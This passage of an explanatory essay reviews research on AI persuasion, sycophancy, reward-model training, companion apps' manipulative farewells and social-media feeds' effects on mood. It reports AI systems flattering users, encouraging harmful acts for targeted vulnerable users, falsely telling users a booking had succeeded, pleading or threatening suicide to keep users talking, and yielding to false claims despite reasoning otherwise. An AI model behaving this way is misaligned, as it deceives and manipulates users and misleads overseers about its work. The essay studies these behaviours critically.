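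Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether studies test written messages or conversations. A written message can only be tailored in advance, while even a chatbot that starts with no information about a person learns from what they type. An experiment on conversations therefore measures only what a profile adds to what the person types, which may already include the useful parts of the profile. The results also depend on the comparison, since a weak generic message is easier to outperform than a chatbot that presents many facts.

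Researchers also measure different things, and people may rate a tailored message as more persuasive without changing their minds. Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Chatbots are poor at guessing personality, so a company that relied on their guesses would send many people the wrong message, which would offset some of the benefit of tailoring for everyone else.

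Small experiments would miss a gain of half a point, so they can't settle the matter. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had Americans debate controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 with a standard chatbot and 0.93 with one that was given their background, views and self-description. The average change was 0.75 for people who only read a statement and searched the web. Each group had about 80 people, and none of these differences was significant. The chatbots' positions changed more than the people's did, and the personalised chatbot's changed the most. A system with detailed information about someone may therefore end up agreeing with them instead of changing their mind, which carries its own risks.

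None of these profiles contained what most worries Harari, a running record of how the person feels. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it. In the study, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, two before the researchers told them about the sensing and two after. The chatbot received the measurements in one conversation of each pair. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

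That is a large difference, and the experiment is a rare direct test of whether reading people makes a chatbot more influential. But the chatbot with the measurements was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. Its confident manner, rather than the data, may have persuaded people. A fairer test would give both chatbots the same instructions but send one of them another person's heart rate. Wei and colleagues also didn't check whether the chatbot's inferences about people's feelings were correct. The experiment had only 24 participants, so a larger one is needed before drawing a general conclusion.

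### AI against human persuaders

People have always faced persuasion from salespeople, preachers and friends, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than people are. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the available studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The results varied with the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a message. In more recent experiments with strong models, AI has mostly been more persuasive than people.

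In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%.

Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the answers right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the correct answers and 78% when humans did. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, scores fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with humans. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

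The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more skilled persuaders. The researchers held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for several hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each persuader discussed British policy with strangers by text. The table shows how far the strangers' opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

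| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Limiting how fast and how much the AI wrote made much more difference. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When held to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

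The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from an unusual skill at reading people. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since whether they felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong.

The AI was also better at raising money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence.

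Chatbots can also be good at getting people to reveal information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, observed 16,000 people in games that rewarded them for keeping information from an AI partner. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the institute, Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at extracting it. If that carries over to ordinary conversation, a chatbot may be able to get people to tell it their secrets, without needing to infer them from subtle clues.

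### When persuasion helps

The quiz takers who heard Claude argue for the right answers ended up better informed and earned more money, so greater influence is not always harmful. In the best-known beneficial case, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including claims about vaccines and faked moon landings. The reduction persisted when they contacted participants again two months later.

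This method relies on evidence and argument, so it fits the definition of rational persuasion well. It also works on beliefs that many people thought argument could hardly change. Losing such a belief could be a considerable relief to someone whose suspicions have cut them off from family and friends.

In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models could also effectively persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a chatbot leaves its users better informed therefore depends mainly on the purpose its makers or operators give it and on how accurate its claims are.

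### How long do the effects last?

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. The longest follow-up was in the contest with expert persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

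About one seventh of the AI's influence thus lasted for most of a year, which is impressive for a single 14-minute text conversation. But the rest faded, so a lasting change would probably require many conversations, which AI companions provide.

Suppose that one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and that 40% of the shift remains a month later. If a person has a similar conversation every month and the effects add up, the total shift approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation and falls to about 7 points before the next. On these assumptions, the shift levels off with repeated conversations, and the opinion drifts back when they stop. More frequent conversations would produce a larger shift, up to the limits of the scale.

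Real effects may not simply add up. Gausen argues that influence accumulates and can grow with repeated exposure. But in the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people increasingly resisted its wrong answers. After they had confidently rejected one of its arguments, they followed it 60% of the time instead of 73%. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

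### From an opinion to an identity

In most of these experiments, paid strangers discussed a subject they hadn't chosen. Outside a study, few people would spend fifteen minutes listening to a chatbot's case on housing policy, so the results may exaggerate what a political campaign could achieve. The same results could understate the influence of an AI companion. The man in the example is willing to talk with his chatbot for an hour without being paid, and he trusts it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. But in the contest with experts, the AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and the man knows far more about his own relationship than most participants knew about the policies they discussed.

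Opinions about policy are also much easier to change than beliefs about oneself. Jiang and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that weakly held attitudes can shift easily, while beliefs tied to a person's identity or morals are far more resistant. Many of the experiments deliberately used issues on which people could plausibly change their minds. Someone who moves from 45 to 58 on a question about taxes may have the same values, loyalties and plans as before, and may have moved because the new position fits them better.

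The petition experiments came closest to addressing identity. One of the eight strategies was identity labelling, in which the persuader encourages people to see themselves as the kind of person who would take the action. A chatbot might tell someone who worries about child poverty that they are clearly a person who stands up for children. Like the other seven strategies, this one increased signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants straight after the conversation how strongly they had felt its effect, but someone can sign because of a flattering label after seven minutes and forget the label by the evening.

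## Why would an AI system play on users' feelings if nobody told it to?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave each chatbot a goal, such as winning support for a policy. But a companion app can learn in training to make people feel guilty about logging off, without anyone giving it that goal, if guilt-inducing replies get better ratings or keep people talking.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main steps in training the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to produce language from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good replies. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, they give it prompts, score its replies, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

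People can't score millions of replies by hand, so developers usually collect a smaller number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores new replies based on whatever the well-liked replies had in common. If raters preferred both accurate answers and hearing that they were right, accuracy and agreement both raise the score. A chatbot trained on these scores may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

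### A reply that pleases now and harms later

Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies when people ask whether to leave a partner. The flattering reply tells them that they are right and the partner is cold. The questioning reply asks what they have already tried. 80% of people who get the flattering reply press thumbs-up, compared with 60% of those who get the questioning one. If the company asked them a month later whether the conversation had helped, 30% of the flattered group would say yes, compared with 55% of the other group. But the company trains only on the thumbs-up, which it gets immediately and for free.

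At the start, the chatbot gives the flattering reply 20% of the time. Each round of training multiplies each reply's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In the first round, the flattering reply gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the questioning reply gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the flattering share rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.64, or 25%. After *n* rounds, the ratio of flattering to questioning replies is 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6)*ⁿ*.

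| Rounds of training | Flattering replies | Users who press thumbs-up | Users who would say a month later that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 70% | 42% |
| 10 | 82% | 76% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 30% |

The company sees approval climb from 64% to 80%, so it has no reason to suspect a problem. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also encourage flattery. No engineer wrote a rule about flattery, and the calculation doesn't include loneliness. If the company had trained on the answers from a month later, the same procedure would have cut flattering replies to about 1% within five rounds.

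This result depends on the invented approval rates. If most people disliked flattery, training on thumbs-up ratings would produce a frank chatbot. Such training causes harm when what people like in the moment differs from what they would endorse later. Feeds that learn from clicks have the same problem.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this process can go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed,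 and users reacted badly if they were told about the error.

Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. The booking chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained larger models from another family.

It isn't realistic for every user to reward bad advice, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% did. Short background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to give sound advice to almost everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%. This earns the highest score because each group hears what it approves of. The model did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so any cue that separated the groups was enough.

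Like trial and error with farewell messages, this kind of training can exploit people without a precise picture of their character. But the simulated users' descriptions were much tidier than a real person's messages, so a real system would often mistake one kind of user for the other.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to catch. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find two vulnerable users on average, with about a 13% chance of finding none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that had learned to target the 2% scored no worse than before training. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, the model did better on such tests but remained nearly as harmful. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings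 had succeeded and instead talked people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training does. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They couldn't test whether a model would slowly shape a person over months, because training became unstable when they tried to optimise over as many as ten steps. But they cite a study by Wen and others in which training on real raters' approval taught models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions.

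### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

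OpenAI's explanation resembles the worked example. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

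This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the episode shows that a system can become more flattering without anyone wanting it to, and that a trial based on users' approval can fail to reveal the problem.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Simple tests of sycophancy no longer reveal much. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with short sycophancy questions. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method.

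Persistent disagreement has more effect. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who disputed another model's correct position for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a false fact, and half assumed a stereotype. The study counted the tested model as giving in if it stated the user's false claim as a general truth. These are the results for the four commercial models.

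| Model | False facts: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which could have biased its own score. One simulated user argued about stoplight sensors for 12 turns before DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in, which few people would do. But someone who returns to the same grievance every evening could reach 25 turns within a week.

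Of the simulated users' tactics, emotional appeals were most closely associated with weaker answers, which models gave in 44% of the turns that used them. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, so the models weren't simply forgetting the facts. During the stoplight argument, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the model then agreed without adding it.

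Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested something closer to the lonely man's question. They gave language models 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, presenting each one from both sides. A model that clears both people of wrongdoing has given contradictory answers. If the man and his partner each consulted such a chatbot about the same quarrel, both would feel vindicated.

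DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself in this way on 43% of the conflicts when Klem and Peters used its public website, and on 82% when they used the programming interface intended for developers. But across the four models and several kinds of sycophancy, the public versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.6 times as high. Most researchers test models through the programming interface, so they may underestimate how much flattery the public receives.

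There has been progress since the GPT-4o episode. Kirgis and colleagues, cited by Klem and Peters, rated overt praise and sycophancy in ChatGPT conversations on a scale that went up to 3. The average was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. But companies can't be ranked overall, because different tests measure different behaviour. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one earlier test and the least on another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models than the ones in these studies.

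### What happens when people say goodbye

A sycophantic chatbot gives people what they seem to want. Some companion apps also pressure people to do what they have just said they don't want to do. Julian De Freitas, who directs the Ethical Intelligence Lab at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues studied the moment when a user says goodbye, because the person clearly means to leave then.

Researchers began by auditing six AI companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they exchanged a few messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded its reply. Two people then checked the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being.

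The overall rate of manipulative replies is "more than 37 percent" in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) and "over one-third" in the most recent summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Both figures fit the same count, 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps other than Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 31% of 1,200 farewells.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

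| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: it complains of getting no answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
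| Premature exit: is the user leaving already? | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: it exists only for the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. In a few cases the apps ignored the goodbye altogether, but the experiments didn't test this.

The headline result of "up to 14 times" more messages comes from the reply that hinted at one more thing to say. People sent 3.60 messages after that reply, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. That is nearly 16 times as many, because the increase alone is just over 14 times the starting figure. The difference amounts to about three more messages, and people stayed 82 seconds longer. Some of that is ordinary conversation, since anyone who hears "one more thing" is likely to ask what it is.

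Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was linked to more messages and more words after all five manipulative replies, but not to more time, which suggests that angry people sent short retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people continued. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

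The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic works without a close relationship. Guilt may depend on one, since a stranger has little reason to feel guilty about leaving Jessie. The man might feel guilty about leaving his chatbot, because he has talked to it most evenings for months.

Blunt tactics hurt the company, because people who read the replies about restraint or neglect were much more inclined to quit. The hint did not have this effect. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas called tactics that people don't recognise "particularly pernicious". Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they recognised it to some extent. According to the HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

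The audit by De Freitas and colleagues doesn't establish why the apps behaved this way. Training for engagement could have produced the behaviour, and so could developers' instructions to the model. A model might also be imitating clingy lovers in the fiction it learned from. The audit's figures give some reason to doubt that the farewells were finely tuned for engagement, since the most common tactic was one of the least effective and the most effective was fairly rare. The audit found no such behaviour in Flourish, which suggests that a company can avoid it if it wants to.

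### Sixteen romances with AI

De Freitas and colleagues studied brief conversations. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Most used dedicated companion apps, and some used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

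Chen and Hiniker found that AI companions escalated the relationship, said they had needs of their own and tried to keep people talking. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion told him it was worried he would leave it once his life improved. Another participant said her companion asked every morning whether she really loved it, and wouldn't accept her answer when she swore that she did. One woman's companion messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend to ask why she was with someone else. When another woman tried to end the relationship with her companion, it threatened to kill itself.

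Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that they serve the product's interests instead of their own. In the most commercial example, an AI companion would quarrel with its user and block her. She used up her free messages trying to make up with it, and then had to pay for more.

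Participants also valued these relationships. One autistic man said that talking about family problems with a companion that claimed to be autistic helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Under the study's own definition, the companion's claim to shared experience might count as exploitation, since it was not autistic and had no family.

A study of 16 people can show that a behaviour happens, what forms it takes and how people make sense of it, but not how common it is. One of the 16 participants (6%) reported a suicide threat. Even if they had been a random sample of users, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share.

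The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the companions changed anyone's sense of self. Chen and Hiniker also had no access to the companies' instructions or training data. They write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but chat excerpts can't show whether the companies designed this behavior deliberately or the model acquired it in training.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

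If nobody planned the behaviour, some philosophers would hesitate to call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, with good reason. Gloomy weather can lead someone in a low mood to a bad decision, but nobody thinks the weather has manipulated them. On this view, an AI companion's pleas for its user to stay are manipulation only if someone at the company intends them.

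The comparison with the weather is incomplete, because rain doesn't adjust to what has worked on people before. If a chatbot pleads because pleading earned higher scores in training, its effect on people explains why it pleads. The model trained by Williams and colleagues gave different advice to users who were identical except for a few words about their character. This behaviour is purposeful in a practical sense, whether or not the system has a mind.

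When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. They draw no firm conclusion about whether the model acted with intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as careless influence. On his account, manipulators want a certain effect and don't choose their methods to show people good reasons. They don't have to intend to trick anyone or hide what they are doing. This describes approval training well, since it keeps whatever raises the score, whether that is a sound argument or a guilt trip.

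Klenk's account has its own difficulties. It could be too broad, since a chatbot might give an accurate answer only because accurate answers earned approval, and few people would call that manipulation. Carelessness also seems to require the ability to take care. A faulty thermostat isn't careless, although the person who installed it may have been. With AI, the charge of carelessness most naturally fits the people who chose the reward and released the product.

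Other definitions focus on what the system does. El-Sayed and colleagues ask whether its output is likely to exploit people's biases and degrade their decisions. Michal Luria, who studies how people relate to computers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that dark patterns in chatbots are interactions that nudge users in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". An outsider can use such tests to identify a harmful method in a transcript without knowing what anyone intended, but can't use them to determine who is to blame for it.

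Blame depends largely on who could have foreseen the behaviour and prevented it. A company chooses what to reward, what to test before release and whether to ask users a month later how things turned out. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". If a company discovers from its records that its AI companion pleads with people who are leaving, it may have been careless until then. If it then keeps the pleading because it increases use, the influence has become intentional and meets even the stricter requirement set by Susser and colleagues.

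Responsibility is harder to assign when several people have shaped a companion. A user of the app created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. That user gave it a possessive personality, perhaps as harmless fiction, but the company ran the model and could have blocked suicide threats in any role. Users who press thumbs-up on flattering replies also influence the model a little, though they can't see the combined effect of millions of conversations, as the company can.

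## What have recommender systems done to users' moods, wants and self-image?

Social media feeds learn from clicks and viewing time much as some chatbots learn from thumbs-up ratings, and have done so for longer. Researchers have tested the feeds in experiments, including one with hundreds of thousands of people and another that lasted six months. These experiments provide good evidence about moods and political attitudes but very little about identity.

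### How a feed learns what people want

In *Recommended Selves*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, Brown (2025) describes how a typical feed works. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then narrows the remaining items, possibly millions of them, to about 500 that might interest the user. It predicts how the user will respond to each one and turns the predictions into a score. It then adjusts the order, for example so that a single account doesn't fill the screen. The user's reactions become data for the next round of predictions.

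In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, a post's score is the probability of a like, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, minus points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Suppose the man who is unsure about his relationship also scrolls through a feed. The system predicts a 30% chance that he will like a friend's holiday photo, a 5% chance that he will comment on it, a 1% chance that he will share it, and a viewing time of 0.1 minutes. The photo scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.95. For a bitter post about ungrateful partners, the figures are 10%, 15%, 8% and 0.3 minutes, so it scores 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.55. He sees the bitter post first, although he is less likely to like it.

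This process can both detect and change what someone wants. Suppose the system starts by estimating that the man has a 10% chance of finishing a video about break-ups, because that is the average for men his age. It shows him a few dozen, and he finishes 30% of them. The system has detected an interest he already had, so it shows him more. Two months later, after watching such videos most evenings, he thinks more often about breaking up and finishes 50% of them. If the videos caused the rise from 30% to 50%, the feed has changed what he wants.

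Both rises look the same in the company's records because in each case the system corrected a prediction that was too low. To tell them apart, the company would have to withhold the videos from a random half of the users who started at 30%, then test everyone's interest two months later. If the users who went without the videos still finished only 30% in that test, the videos caused the increase. If they also finished 50%, something else caused it, such as relationships that were getting worse anyway.

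*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation. These systems are usually defended on the grounds that they estimate people's preferences and then satisfy them. The man's case shows one difficulty with this defence, since satisfying his new appetite for break-up videos may not count in the feed's favour if the feed created that appetite.

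A feed can also be wrong about what people want. Brown imagines someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, watched it while thinking it was a waste of time, hated it, or looked up because their spouse was talking. A system that records only viewing time treats all of these as interest.

### Do feeds change people's moods?

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time they viewed their feed. For others, the same was true of posts containing a negative word. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users'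 own posts.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ, and about two thirds of people are within one of the average.)

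Word counts are also an indirect measure of mood, since people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. But the results count against the theory that other people's good news makes users miserable, because users wrote slightly more cheerfully when they saw more of it. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That may justify public concern, but it doesn't mean that any particular user's mood changed noticeably.

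The experiment became notorious because Facebook hadn't asked people before including them. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked on the study, decided that its programme for protecting research participants didn't cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. This objection concerns the method, so it would stand even if the experiment had found no effect.

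Other researchers have paid people to leave social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team included employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, but Meta could not block publication. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off it for the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

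Leaving Facebook improved people's combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to just above 52% of it. It is about a fifth of the average benefit of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy.

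Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for the other groups of Instagram users were less than half as large, and none was distinguishable from zero. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the comparison wasn't planned in advance, so the result needs replication.

A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change.

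The experiment probably doesn't measure what life is like without social media. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it on other apps. Participants' friends also stayed on the platforms. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those willing to leave for the money may not be typical. Seven smaller experiments found a larger benefit, averaging 0.11 standard deviations.

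None of these experiments can show whether the ranking of posts affected people's moods, because people who leave Facebook also give up the photos, messages from groups and advertisements. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change which posts they see first.

### What happens when researchers change the ranking?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feeds of 806 Americans. One contained the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, largely by predicted engagement, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, with no labels showing which version each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed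 from the most recent tweets.

| What participants rated | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger they felt on reading it | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Happiness they felt on reading it | +0.12 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

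Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and people said they wanted them less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and made people happier. However, it was less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant but also do more to confirm what they already believe.

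That earlier study captured a single moment, so it couldn't show whether the feelings lasted. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). After a three-day baseline period, a browser extension changed the users' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them.

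People who saw fewer such posts reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while scrolling, on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of them had about the same effect in the opposite direction. When Piccardi and colleagues asked about emotions again after the experiment, the differences were no longer significant. Feelings towards the other party still differed, by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. A feed can therefore change how people feel without their realising it, though in this case the effect on mood was brief.

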